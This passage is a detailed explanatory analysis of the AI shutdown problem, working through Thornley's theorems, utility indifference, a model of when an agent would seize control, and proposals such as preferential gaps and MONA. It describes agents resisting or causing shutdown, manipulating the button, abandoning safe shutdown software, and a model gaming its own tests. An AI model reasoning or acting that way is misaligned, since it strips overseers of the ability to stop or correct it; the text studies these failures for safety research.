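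| | Long, 0 facts | Long, 1 | Long, 2 | Long, 3 | Long, 4 | Long, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short, 0 facts** | Neither | Long | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| **Short, 1** | Short | Neither | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| **Short, 2** | Short | Short | Neither | Long | Long | Long |
| **Short, 3** | Short | Short | Short | Neither | Long | Long |
| **Short, 4** | Short | Short | Short | Short | Neither | Long |
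| **Short, 5** | Short | Short | Short | Short | Short | Neither |

Other agents have fewer matches. An agent that values a long life exactly as much as one extra fact has five. One that values it as much as half a fact has none, so it prefers one option in each of the 36 pairs.

The proportion of matches also shrinks as the agent draws finer distinctions. With 100 levels of success for each length, there are 10,000 pairs, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 100 of them, or 1%.

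### From preferences to manipulation

Some pairs of lives will come up much more often than others, so we can't count the situations in which an agent would manipulate its button just by counting pairs. An agent that keeps running usually keeps discovering facts, so it will seldom face a choice between a short life with five facts and a long life with none. This probably makes shutdown-averse agents more common than shutdown-seeking ones, although the theorem doesn't imply that either kind is more common.

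The theorem also applies to lotteries, which gives a better reason to expect trouble. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the lottery it expects if somebody presses the button and the one it expects if nobody does. Then it learns of a new archive that it could search if it keeps running. This improves its prospects if nobody presses the button, so by the theorem it now prefers that nobody press it, and by the First Theorem it will try to prevent a press if it can. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. In the 2025 paper, Thornley describes exact indifference between short and long lives as a "knife edge" that designers will rarely hit.

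A preference for shutdown is the less dangerous of the two failures. Thornley points out that an agent with this preference can still be shut down. But it is less useful, particularly if it deliberately misbehaves to make people press the shutdown button.

### The premise about usefulness

This argument assumes, but the theorem doesn't prove, that a useful agent must have preferences between many pairs of same-length lives. Thornley calls this "a reasonable minimum". It doesn't require the agent to care how long it runs, only what it achieves in a given length of time. The theorem shows that an agent with those preferences also has preferences between lives of different lengths.

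The premise is easier to defend under Thornley's behavioral definition of preference, because an agent that lacked a preference between discovering five facts and discovering two would sometimes choose two. On the earlier reading, it might still choose five every time out of habit. Thornley also concedes that the example is too precise, since a useful agent could be indifferent between some numbers of facts as long as it generally preferred more.

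We can work out how much a designer would gain by making the agent less discriminating. We keep the same twelve lives but let the agent treat some numbers of facts as equally good.

| What the agent distinguishes | Most pairs that can lack a preference | Fewest pairs that carry one |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of facts from 0 to 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Only 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 facts | 12 | 24 |
| Only no facts and at least one | 26 | 10 |
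| Nothing | 36 | 0 |

The agent in the third row has far fewer preferences about shutdown, but it has no reason to look for a second fact. Thornley rejects this solution because it would make the agent much less useful.

Having few preferences limits an agent less in some jobs. A robot sent to fetch one coffee needs to distinguish only between success and failure. But until it has fetched the coffee, it prefers running longer and succeeding to shutting down early and failing. That preference is enough to make it resist interruption during the job, when somebody is most likely to want to interrupt it.

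### The earlier result about expected utility

Soares and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2015 for agents that maximize expected utility. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function describes the agent's ordinary goal, and another rewards it for shutting down. The agent's combined utility function equals the first if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does.

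The designer has to choose how large to make the reward for shutting down. The size matters a great deal when the two functions are combined, because the agent compares the reward with what it could achieve by continuing. With the shutdown function alone, any size would work as long as shutting down scored higher than not shutting down.

Suppose the agent's ordinary goal is worth 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and nobody presses it. If the agent manipulates the button and nobody presses it, the goal is worth 9. The probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent chooses Leave, 0.1 if it chooses Prevent and 0.9 if it chooses Cause. The expected utilities are as follows.

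| Reward for shutting down | Leave | Prevent | Cause | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 | Cause |

With these numbers, the agent chooses Prevent if the reward is below 7.75 and Cause if it is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist in general. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, a low enough reward makes the agent prefer that action to leaving the button alone. A high enough reward does the same for any costly action that makes a press more likely.

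Between the thresholds, the agent would lose more by manipulating than it would gain. If it would lose only 0.1 by manipulating, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. As that loss approaches zero, the range narrows to a reward of exactly 10, the value of continuing.

The theorem assumes completeness by using one utility function for both cases, which makes any reward for shutting down comparable with the value of continuing. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, also attributes the difficulty to completeness, arguing that expected utility maximizers can't behave as we want because they have no gaps in their preferences.

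Thornley's theorem is more general because it doesn't assume that agents maximize expected utility. It covers agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, provided their preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the option set. It also covers agents with lexicographic preferences, which can be complete and transitive even when no real-valued function represents them.

The 2015 result is also stronger because it accounts for the cost of manipulation and shows which action the agent prefers, while the Second Theorem is only about preferences between outcomes. Thornley needs the First Theorem to get from those preferences to actions, and a third theorem to deal with costs.

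### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues' example suggests a remedy. The designer could keep the reward for shutting down equal to the value of continuing by having the agent recalculate the reward whenever its prospects change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI would ordinarily have reason to take control of the explosives or the guard, but not if it were indifferent to being destroyed. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015) extended the method to agents whose makers replace one goal with another.

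In the version Soares and colleagues analyze, the designer adds a correcting term to the agent's utility if somebody presses the button. For each action, the term equals the ordinary utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the shutdown utility it would expect if somebody did. The agent therefore expects the same total with or without a press. In the numerical example, Leave is now worth 10 and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9, whatever the probabilities. The agent won't give up any utility, however little, just to change the chance of a press.

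The Second Theorem doesn't apply to this agent because the agent violates Option Set Independence, as in the earlier example with options A, B and C. Its compensation depends on how well it could do by continuing, so adding a better way to continue raises the value of shutting down.

The commenter who disputed that example described the agent as an ordinary expected utility maximizer that believes nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does act this way before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. On this description, the agent's preferences can stay fixed, and it escapes the First Theorem because it acts as if it cannot change the chance of a press. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so choosing between them does not make the agent any safer.

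Violating Option Set Independence is not obviously a defect in itself. Thorstad notes that Amartya Sen, among others, has challenged the condition. The problem is how this particular agent behaves.

One problem is that the agent will try to "manage the news". Suppose its ordinary goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The correcting term gives it the same amount if the arm does press the button. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad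 luck, so that people press the button for it.

The agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose one program stops the machinery safely when someone presses the shutdown button, and another is very slightly better for construction but leaves the machinery running. The agent chooses the second program, however much the shutdown function penalizes the result, because the correcting term fully offsets the penalty.

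The coin example counts against the agent on Thornley's version of the shutdown problem because the agent causes a press. Soares and colleagues think the agent might avoid this problem if it reasoned about what its actions cause instead of conditioning on the button staying unpressed. They consider the machinery problem harder because compensation is central to the method. They write that Armstrong's version avoids it, but Armstrong, one of their co-authors, is less confident. He lists the failure to preserve the system among the open issues and suggests that a small change might resolve them. He also says an indifferent agent might dismantle the button for raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

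Benavoli and colleagues propose a different kind of dependence. In their model, each option has two parts: whether the robot shuts down and what it does for its task. They assume that the robot's preferences are complete and that its preferences about each part don't depend on the other. They prove that the robot will always obey the human's shutdown instruction, whatever the task, only if its preference about shutting down depends on that instruction. A designer could achieve this by giving the robot a bonus for obeying that is larger than any possible difference in task value.

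Here the preference depends on the instruction, not on the available options. If we count the instruction as part of the trajectory, Option Set Independence still holds, so the Second Theorem applies again. Suppose the task is worth 5 if the human tells the robot to continue and 2 if the human says to stop. The robot gets the bonus for obeying either way, so it prefers to hear "continue". Benavoli and colleagues' model takes the instruction as given, which leaves out the possibility that the robot would try to influence it.

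## The Third Theorem: patient agents with complete preferences pay to influence the button

The First Theorem assumes that manipulating the button uses no resources, but real manipulation takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. The agent therefore has what Thornley calls "resource-preserving reasons" for leaving the button alone. Thornley uses his Third Theorem to argue against relying on these reasons to deter an agent. Roughly, if an agent has complete preferences and will wait for a larger gain, it will also give something up to prevent or cause shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

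### Describing a life by its utilities

The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness from the Second Theorem. It also assumes that we can measure how well the agent achieves its goal at each timestep with a real number, called its utility. For the fact-discovering agent, utility could be the number of facts it discovers at that timestep.

We can then write a trajectory as a list of utilities. If somebody presses the button, the list ends with "shutdown". For example, (6, 2, shutdown) is a life of length two in which the agent discovers six facts, then two more, and shuts down at the third timestep.

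**Pareto Indifference** requires the agent to be indifferent between any two trajectories that have the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. The agent can still care when shutdown happens. But if it discovers the same facts at the same times in two trajectories of equal length, it must be indifferent between them, even if in one of them it also uses some spare time to bribe the person guarding the button.

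An agent trained to dislike manipulation would prefer the life without the bribe, so it would violate Pareto Indifference. If we instead count the dislike as a loss of utility, the agent could satisfy the condition, but the dislike would be just one more loss to weigh against the benefits of manipulation.

### Patience

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it receives its utility, so it is indifferent between the lives (1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown) and (0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown), which contain the same utilities in a different order. The theorem also holds for agents much less patient than this.

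To state the condition, let *i* be the agent's utility at some timestep and *j* its utility at a later one. The letters *a*, *b* and *c* stand for whatever comes before, between and after these two timesteps, and any of them can be empty. We compare three lives of the same length:

- **Long** is (*a*, *i*, *b*, *j*, *c*).
- **Invest** is (*a*, *i* − *e*, *b*, *j* + *ke*, *c*). The agent gives up an amount *e* early and gains *ke* later.
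- **Indulge** is (*a*, *i* + *e*, *b*, *j* − *le*, *c*). The agent takes an extra *e* early and loses *le* later.

**Patience** holds for a particular choice of these values if the agent prefers Invest to Long and Long to Indulge. Such an agent accepts an early loss for a large enough later gain, and refuses an early gain that leads to too large a later loss. **Minimal Patience** requires Patience to hold for at least one choice of values with *e* greater than zero.

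An agent without even Minimal Patience would always maximize its utility at the next timestep. A timestep lasts only as long as one action, so Thornley expects such an agent would seem to us "flailing wildly". A useful agent would need to satisfy Patience for many choices of values, with *k* and *l* not too large.

### The three cases of the proof

A fourth life, **Short**, is (*a*, *i*, *b*, shutdown). It is the same as Long until somebody presses the button, just before the agent would have received *j*. By Completeness, the agent prefers Long to Short, prefers Short to Long, or is indifferent between them.

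1. **The agent prefers Long to Short.** By Patience, it prefers Invest to Long. By Transitivity, it prefers Invest to Short. It would rather lose *e* early and keep running than keep *e* and shut down.
2. **The agent prefers Short to Long.** By Patience, it prefers Long to Indulge. By Transitivity, it prefers Short to Indulge. It would rather go without the extra *e* and shut down than take it and keep running.
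3. **The agent is indifferent between Long and Short.** It prefers Invest to Long, so it also prefers Invest to Short. It prefers Long to Indulge, so it also prefers Short to Indulge. Both of the earlier conclusions hold.

In every case, the agent is willing to give up *e* at an early timestep to get a life without shutdown or one with it. Without Completeness, there would be a fourth case that these arguments do not cover, in which the agent has a preferential gap between Long and Short.

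For example, let Long be (5, 5, shutdown), Invest (3, 8, shutdown), Indulge (7, 2, shutdown) and Short (5, shutdown). Suppose an agent values each life by the total number of facts it discovers, plus or minus a fixed amount if it runs for a second timestep. The table shows how three such agents value the four lives.

| Value of running for a second timestep | Invest | Long | Indulge | Short | Sacrifice the agent would make |
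|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 5 | Two early facts to avoid shutdown |
| −5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Two early facts for either, depending on the choice |
| −8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Two early facts to bring about shutdown |

All three agents rank the long lives in the same order and differ only in where they place Short. Wherever Short falls in the ranking, the agent prefers Invest to Short or Short to Indulge.

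The second agent also shows a limit of the theorem. It would give up two facts to avoid shutdown if it could then discover eight more, as in Invest. But if it could discover only the original five, it would rather shut down, because it values the resulting life, (3, 5, shutdown), at 3. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent will give up *e* just to continue as it would have anyway. In the first and third cases, it implies that the agent will give up *e* for a continuation that is better by *ke*.

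### Fifty facts now or 101 later

Thornley illustrates the theorem with a larger sacrifice. To be even minimally useful, a fact-discovering agent should prefer discovering no facts now and 101 at the next timestep to discovering 50 now and none at the next, if everything afterwards is the same. When shutdown follows those two timesteps in both cases, the agent therefore prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown).

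Thornley also supposes that the agent is indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown). By Transitivity, it must prefer (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown). It would give up 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts then.

The example assumes that the agent is indifferent between two lives of different lengths: (50, 0, shutdown), which has length two, and (50, shutdown), which has length one. This assumption is easy to miss, because running for another timestep without discovering anything seems to make no difference to an agent that counts facts. Completeness alone implies only that the agent either prefers one of these lives or is indifferent between them.

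The conclusion would still follow if the agent preferred (50, 0, shutdown) to (50, shutdown), but it could fail if the agent had the opposite preference. Suppose the agent dislikes running for a second timestep as much as it would dislike losing 60 facts. It then values (0, 101, shutdown) at 41 and (50, shutdown) at 50, so it will not give up 50 facts to keep running. But it values (100, 0, shutdown) at only 40, so it would give up 50 facts to shut down a timestep earlier.

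The example also shows why a more patient agent would sacrifice more to avoid shutdown. The later gain is still 101 facts, and the agent is still indifferent about an empty timestep. If the agent gives a fact half as much weight when it comes one timestep later, it would give up as many as 50 facts to avoid shutdown. If it gives the later fact nine-tenths of the weight, it would give up as many as 90, and if it is perfectly patient, as many as 100. In the general theorem, a more patient agent accepts smaller values of *k* and *l*, so *e* can be larger if the later amounts *ke* and *le* stay fixed.

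### From preferences to spending on the button

The theorem proves that the agent has certain preferences between trajectories. Thornley then writes that these preferences "suggest" a willingness to spend time, energy and computing power to influence the button. An earlier version of the abstract used "show", which the published version weakens to "suggest".

The inference is strong when manipulation is certain to work. Suppose the agent can turn Short into Invest by spending some resources. Under Pareto Indifference, the agent doesn't care whether it lost *e* by manipulating the button or in some other way. It prefers Invest to Short, so if these are its only two options, it reliably manipulates the button.

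Real manipulation can fail, and the agent may lose the resources anyway. The theorem does not cover this case because its conditions do not determine how the agent weighs a chance of success against a certain loss of resources. To cover it, we have to add an assumption, such as that the agent maximizes the expected number of facts.

With the numbers from Thornley's example, such an agent discovers 50 facts at the first timestep if it leaves the button alone and none if it manipulates it. In either case, it discovers 101 facts at the second timestep if nobody presses the button. By manipulating the button, the agent gives up 50 facts and gains 101 facts multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a press. Manipulation is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by more than 49.5 percentage points, for example from 90% to 40%.

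This requirement is demanding, but it becomes much weaker when the agent has more to lose. If the agent could discover a million facts by continuing, it would give up the same 50 facts to reduce the chance of a press by slightly more than one in 20,000. A patient agent has more to lose because it gives weight to more of what it could do later.

The inference also depends on what the agent can do. A willingness to spend resources on influencing the button is harmless if no available action affects it, and the theorem doesn't show how often such actions are available. Thornley's claim that agents would "in many cases" spend resources on the button therefore relies on a judgment about the situations capable agents will face. That judgment seems reasonable for agents that can run code and communicate with people.

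### How the price rises with patience

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. The agent receives one unit of reward at each timestep while it runs. At each timestep, people shut it down with probability *p*, and after shutdown it receives nothing. The agent can seize control immediately, which permanently removes the risk of shutdown. If it does, it loses an amount *C* and the reward for that timestep.

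The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one timestep later is worth γ times as much, a reward two timesteps later γ² times as much, and so on. Seizing control is worthwhile if *C* is less than

*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The first term is the value of running forever from the next timestep. The second is the value of running now and accepting the risk of shutdown.

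Saklakov's examples mostly change the discount factor and the risk together. To see the effect of patience alone, we can hold the risk at 1% per timestep.

| Discount factor γ | Highest cost worth paying, in timesteps of reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None: the agent would not seize control even if *C* were zero |
| 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 908 |

The amount rises steeply because a patient agent gives great weight to the distant future, which shutdown would take away. The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that seizing control always succeeds. It also assigns shutdown a value of zero, so the agent's preferences are complete and it never has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

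Thorstad discusses a different result about patience, from a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behavior in the states it visited during training.

Suppose shutting down is the best action under one of these reward functions. We can make a second function by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future little enough, shutting down is no longer the best action under the second function. The two functions are equally likely, and more states of this kind give more functions that favor staying on.

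Thorstad objects that training does teach agents something about unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason to doubt that all the reward functions are equally likely, but it does not affect the Third Theorem, which starts from the agent's preferences and makes no assumption about how training produced them.

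### Training agents to be impatient

If patience makes agents willing to make sacrifices to influence the button, a designer could train them to be impatient. Thornley suggests rewarding an agent more for discovering facts early than late. This seems promising because less patient agents will sacrifice less, but any agent with Minimal Patience will still sacrifice something to influence the button. Making an agent more useful also generally requires making it more patient, which increases the sacrifices it will make. Impatience doesn't help when manipulating the button requires no sacrifice. The First Theorem has no condition about patience, so an impatient agent that prefers to keep running will still choose Prevent in a shutdown-influencing state.

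Long tasks make the trade-off severe. Suppose an agent acts once per second. To give a fact it discovers tomorrow at least half the weight of one it discovers now, it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.999992 per second. If it expects to run for a day on average before people shut it down, Saklakov's formula implies that it would give up as much as about 20 hours of its normal output to remove the risk of shutdown. By contrast, a discount factor of 0.99 per second, which Saklakov describes as very far-sighted, halves the weight of a fact discovered only 69 seconds from now.

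For Thornley, the key question about this approach is whether people can ensure that manipulation always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. That looks difficult for agents that work on computers, where disabling a shutdown script might take a single command. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, compares this condition with Benavoli and colleagues' proposal to rank compliance above any gain in the task. Such a ranking would deter even the most patient agent, but only from the kinds of manipulation it covers.

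Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists limited planning horizons as a possible safety measure. It warns that a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term, which would make them unsuitable for many uses.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this drawback by separating foresight from patience. During training, its method rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, but never for the later results themselves. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, yet the agent can still learn to make long-term investments if the overseer recognizes their value.

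In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, which earned it high reward for poor code. With the new method, it earned less reward during training but wrote better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. The experiment did not involve a shutdown button, but it shows that removing the incentive to plan ahead can prevent one kind of long-term manipulation.

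A drawback of the method is that an agent trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. They also note that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving of an action.

This approach does not make the agent impatient in Thornley's sense, which would be one way to escape the Third Theorem. If the agent reliably gives up 50 facts now to discover 101 later, it has the preference that Patience requires on the behavioral definition, even if it learned to do so from an overseer's approval. To leave the button alone, it would have to refuse the same loss when the purpose was to manipulate the button. It might learn to do this if the overseer approved of investing in research and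 disapproved of interfering with the button, but it would then violate Pareto Indifference. Its safety would depend on how well it had learned what the overseer disapproves of.

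## Why the proofs fail when preferences have gaps

The proofs of the Second and Third Theorems each use Completeness once. Both steps can fail for an agent with preferential gaps, and Thornley mentions training agents to violate Completeness as work in progress. But a theorem's conclusion can still be true when its proof fails, so to show that the conclusions depend on Completeness, we need a countermodel, meaning an agent that meets all the other conditions but lacks the preferences described in the conclusions.

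The proposal that came out of this work is to train agents to satisfy **Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories**, or POST. In the 2025 paper, Thornley defines it with two clauses:

1. When two trajectories are equally long, the agent often prefers one of them.
2. When their lengths differ, it never does.

An earlier version, in the 2024 post, required a preferential gap between every pair of different-length trajectories, while the later version requires only a lack of preference. The difference hardly matters. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between a short trajectory and a long one, but prefers a second short trajectory to the first. By the second clause, it also lacks a preference between the second short trajectory and the long one. The improvement did not create a preference, so the agent has a preferential gap between the original pair. The two versions differ only for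 pairs in which neither trajectory is better or worse than any other of its own length.

### An agent that discriminates without comparing lengths

The agent in our earlier example can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. We keep its rankings of the six short lives and of the six long ones, but delete every comparison between a short life and a long one. The agent now weakly prefers one life to another exactly when both have the same length and the first contains at least as many facts.

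These preferences are transitive. If the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, then all three lives have the same length and A contains at least as many facts as C, so the agent weakly prefers A to C. Option Set Independence also holds, because the rule depends only on the two lives being compared. The agent still discriminates between lives, with a strict preference in all 15 pairs of short lives and all 15 pairs of long ones.

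The Second Theorem's conclusion is nevertheless false. The agent lacks a preference between the short life with three facts and the long life with three facts. It prefers the short life with four facts to the short life with three, so by the theorem it should also prefer the short life with four facts to the long life with three, but it has no preference between those two. The other three parts of the conclusion fail in the same way. Under Completeness, the agent had to have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs that combine a short life with a long one, whereas without Completeness this agent has a preference in none of them.

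The theorem covers lotteries as well as single lives, so the countermodel needs a rule for lotteries too. We can use a set of utility functions, as we did for the ice cream customer. For every real number *c*, the set contains one function that counts the facts in a life and adds *c* if the life is long. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function gives the first at least as high an expected value.

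If two lotteries give different probabilities to a long life, a large positive *c* favors one and a large negative *c* favors the other, so the agent has a gap between them. If they give it the same probability, *c* cancels out and the agent prefers the lottery with more expected facts. These preferences are transitive because "at least as high on every function" is a transitive relation. Other rules for lotteries give the same preferences between single lives, but the choice of rule greatly affects what the agent does about its button.

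### Patience without a price on shutdown

A similar agent is a counterexample to the Third Theorem without Completeness. It ranks lives of equal length by the total number of facts they contain, and has a gap between any two lives of different lengths. Two lives with the same utility at every timestep and the same shutdown time have the same length and total, so the agent is indifferent between them, as Pareto Indifference requires. The agent is also perfectly patient, because the total doesn't depend on the order of its parts.

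In the earlier example, this agent prefers Invest (3, 8, shutdown) to Long (5, 5, shutdown) and Long to Indulge (7, 2, shutdown), because the three lives total 11, 10 and 9 facts. According to the theorem, it should then prefer Invest to Short (5, shutdown) or Short to Indulge. It has neither preference, because Short has length one and the others have length two.

The proof fails at its first step, which assumes that the agent either prefers one of Long and Short to the other or is indifferent between them. The agent is patient, so it still prefers Invest to Long, but without a comparison between Long and Short, we can't use Transitivity to derive anything further from that preference.

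Thornley's example of 50 facts now or 101 later breaks down at the corresponding point. In the original example, the agent was indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown), but under POST it has a gap between them. It still prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown), so it will give up 50 facts now for 101 later, or even for 51. Although it is as patient as an agent can be, it does not prefer to make any sacrifice, however small, for a longer or shorter life.

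That is weaker than refusing to make the sacrifice. Under the behavioral definition of preference, an agent choosing between Invest and Short would sometimes pick Invest, giving up two early facts and avoiding shutdown. Ruling this out requires further conditions on how the agent treats lotteries.

### How one comparison spreads

The problem comes from comparisons between trajectories of different lengths. Both countermodels are complete within each length, so a designer doesn't have to give up Completeness everywhere. In his later proofs, Thornley even assumes that the agent's preferences are complete among lotteries that involve only one trajectory length.

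Transitivity makes it difficult for a designer to remove most of these comparisons and leave only a few. Suppose we add a single preference to the example of the twelve lives, for the long life with three facts over the short life with three.

- The agent likes the long lives with four and five facts even more than the long life with three. That makes three long lives.
- It likes the short lives with two, one and no facts even less than the short life with three. That makes four short lives.
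- By Transitivity, it must prefer each of the three long lives to each of the four short ones.

One preference has therefore fixed 3 × 4 = 12 of the 36 pairs. The other 24 can remain gaps.

Indifference implies more preferences than a strict preference does, because it implies them in both directions. Suppose instead that the agent is indifferent between the long and short lives with three facts. It must then prefer the long lives with three, four or five facts to the short lives with three or fewer, except in the pair where it is indifferent, which gives 12 − 1 = 11 strict preferences. By the same reasoning, it must prefer the short lives with three, four or five facts to the long lives with three or fewer, except in that pair. This gives another 11, for a total of 22.

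| | Long, 0 facts | Long, 1 | Long, 2 | Long, 3 | Long, 4 | Long, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short, 0 facts** | Gap | Gap | Gap | Long | Long | Long |
| **Short, 1** | Gap | Gap | Gap | Long | Long | Long |
| **Short, 2** | Gap | Gap | Gap | Long | Long | Long |
| **Short, 3** | Short | Short | Short | Indifferent | Long | Long |
| **Short, 4** | Short | Short | Short | Short | Gap | Gap |
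| **Short, 5** | Short | Short | Short | Short | Gap | Gap |

Only 13 gaps can survive: the nine pairs where both lives contain fewer than three facts, and the four where both contain more.

The effect is no weaker when success is divided into finer levels. With 100 levels for each length, numbered 0 to 99, there are 10,000 pairs of one long life and one short life. Preferring the long life at level 50 to the short life at level 50 determines the preference in 50 × 51 = 2,550 of these pairs, about a quarter. Indifference between the same two lives forces a strict preference in 5,098 pairs, about half.

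The number of pairs a preference settles depends on which lives it compares. A preference for the long life with *j* facts over the short life with *i* facts settles (6 − *j*)(*i* + 1) of the 36 pairs. Preferring the worst long life to the best short one therefore settles all 36, while preferring the best long life to the worst short one settles only that pair. Indifference between a long life and a short one always forces at least 10 strict preferences.

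These counts assume Transitivity. A badly trained agent with inconsistent preferences might have a stray preference between lengths without it leading to others. But Thornley expects capable agents to satisfy Transitivity, and if they do, a single training mistake can affect a large share of their choices about shutdown.

### Local and global gaps

The preference for the best long life over the worst short one affects only one pair because the example stops at five facts. Most real tasks have no such limit, so the preference is less harmless there than it looks in the example.

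Suppose an agent prefers one life to another of a different length only if the first contains at least six more facts. Among the twelve lives, it has a preference gap in all 36 pairs of different-length lives and satisfies POST. If we add a long life with six facts, the agent prefers it to the short life with none, which violates POST.

This agent's gaps are **local**, meaning that a small improvement to one option leaves the gap open but a large enough improvement closes it. A **global** gap stays open however large the improvement. POST requires global gaps between lives of different lengths. As Thornley puts it in the 2024 post, no sweetening or souring can induce a preference between them.

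Population ethics, which partly concerns how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has studied the same distinction. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) requires completeness only among populations of the same size in its first main result. It compares populations of different sizes using critical levels, the amounts of wellbeing above which an additional life makes things better. If there is one critical level, all populations are comparable. If there is a bounded range of them, one population counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range, so some populations are not comparable. If every real number is a critical level, no two populations of different sizes are comparable.

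The amount *c* plays a similar role for the fact-discovering agent, since it is the number of facts a long life is worth in itself. We can vary the range of *c* and see how wide the gaps become.

| Values of *c* that must agree | Pairs with no preference, out of 36 | Extra facts needed to create a preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 6 (all indifference) | 1 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 16 | 2 |
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 24 | 3 |
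| −5.5 to 5.5 | 36 | 6 |
| Every real number | 36 | No number is enough |

The last two agents behave identically in every choice among the twelve lives, so neither small-stakes tests nor training can distinguish them.

They differ when the stakes are higher. If the agent in the fourth row counts total facts, as in Thornley's example, it has a gap between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown), because it ranks the longer life higher for some values of *c* and lower for others. Thornley's derivation therefore fails for this agent, as it did under POST. But the agent values (0, 101, shutdown) at 101 − 5.5 = 95.5 or more on all of its functions, and (50, shutdown) at 50 on all of them, so it prefers the longer life and will give up 50 facts at the first timestep to get it.

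An agent can have a gap where the proof needs a comparison and still have the unwanted preference described in the theorem. A wide local gap may hold throughout training and then fail when the stakes rise, as a trained aversion to manipulating the button may.

A global gap has a simpler structure than a local one. In the countermodels, the agent can compare two lives exactly when they have the same length, so length alone divides lives into separate groups. Local gaps don't allow such a division. The agent in the fourth row can compare the short life with no facts to both the long life with six and the short life with five, but it can't compare those two to each other.

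### Whether unlimited gaps are plausible

The gaps in the familiar human examples all seem to be local, in that a large enough improvement to one option would create a preference. Thornley suggests that you probably have a gap between some career as an accountant and some career as a clown. At the right pair of salaries, you would lack a preference, and a slightly better offer for one of them wouldn't change that. A raise of ten million dollars probably would. Enough free ice cream would presumably also settle the choice between pistachio and mint. These cases are good evidence that a lack of preference can survive some improvements, but they don't show that anyone has one that survives every improvement, and perhaps no one does.

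Thornley first answers suspicion about gaps with the more modest claim that they are possible and conceptually coherent. The countermodels support this claim even for global gaps, since they describe preferences that have such gaps and are still transitive. Possibility may be most of what Thornley needs from the theory, because he places the shutdown problem in what he calls "constructive decision theory", which studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. An artificial agent can be well designed even if its preferences would be strange in a human.

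The behavioral definition also makes a global gap easier to understand. An agent has one if it chooses at random between a short life and a long one, however many facts either contains. Thornley calls POST a simple condition and is therefore optimistic about training agents to satisfy it. A global gap is simpler than a local one in one respect, because the agent only has to register that two lengths differ, without weighing the difference against anything else. But training may not produce the simpler rule, since it can present only a limited range of stakes, and a wide local gap would fit the same data as a global one. The training method has worked in simple settings, but those results don't show how an agent would choose if a far better long life became available.

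Thornley also points to a parallel in moral philosophy. Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* defends a theory on which one population is at least as good as another if and only if both contain the same number of people and the first has at least as much total wellbeing. The theory therefore completely ranks populations of the same size but never ranks populations of different sizes against each other. If we replace people with timesteps and wellbeing with facts, we get the agent in the second countermodel.

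Bader makes these gaps unlimited because he thinks that what matters is what is good for people, and that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. A comparison needs two lives, and a person who never exists has no life to compare, however happy they would have been. He acknowledges that some people may find a theory with so much incomparability unsatisfactory. One consequence that is hard to accept is that a world of a million very happy people is not better than a world of a million and one miserable people.

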